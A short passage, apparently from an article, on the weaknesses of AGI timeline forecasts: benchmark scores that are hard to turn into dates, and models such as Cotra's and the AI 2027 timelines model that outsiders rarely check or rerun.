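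Even accurate scores may be hard to turn into a date for AGI. A system that beats people in 80% of subjects could be close to AGI or far from it, depending on how difficult the remaining 20% are. Forecasters can track each ability, but they still have to guess which one AI will acquire last.

Few outsiders check the models that produce the most influential AGI dates. Weather services compare competing models with the weather every day, but AGI models get no such check, and each is usually built by one person or a small team. Critics have examined the assumptions in Cotra's model, but Sarma and colleagues found no systematic effort by independent researchers to reproduce such results or look for coding errors. The AI 2027 timelines model contained a programming error that its developers disclosed eight months after publishing it. Nobody can test a model against the arrival of AGI yet, but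 another team can rerun the code, change the assumptions and see how far the predicted date moves.
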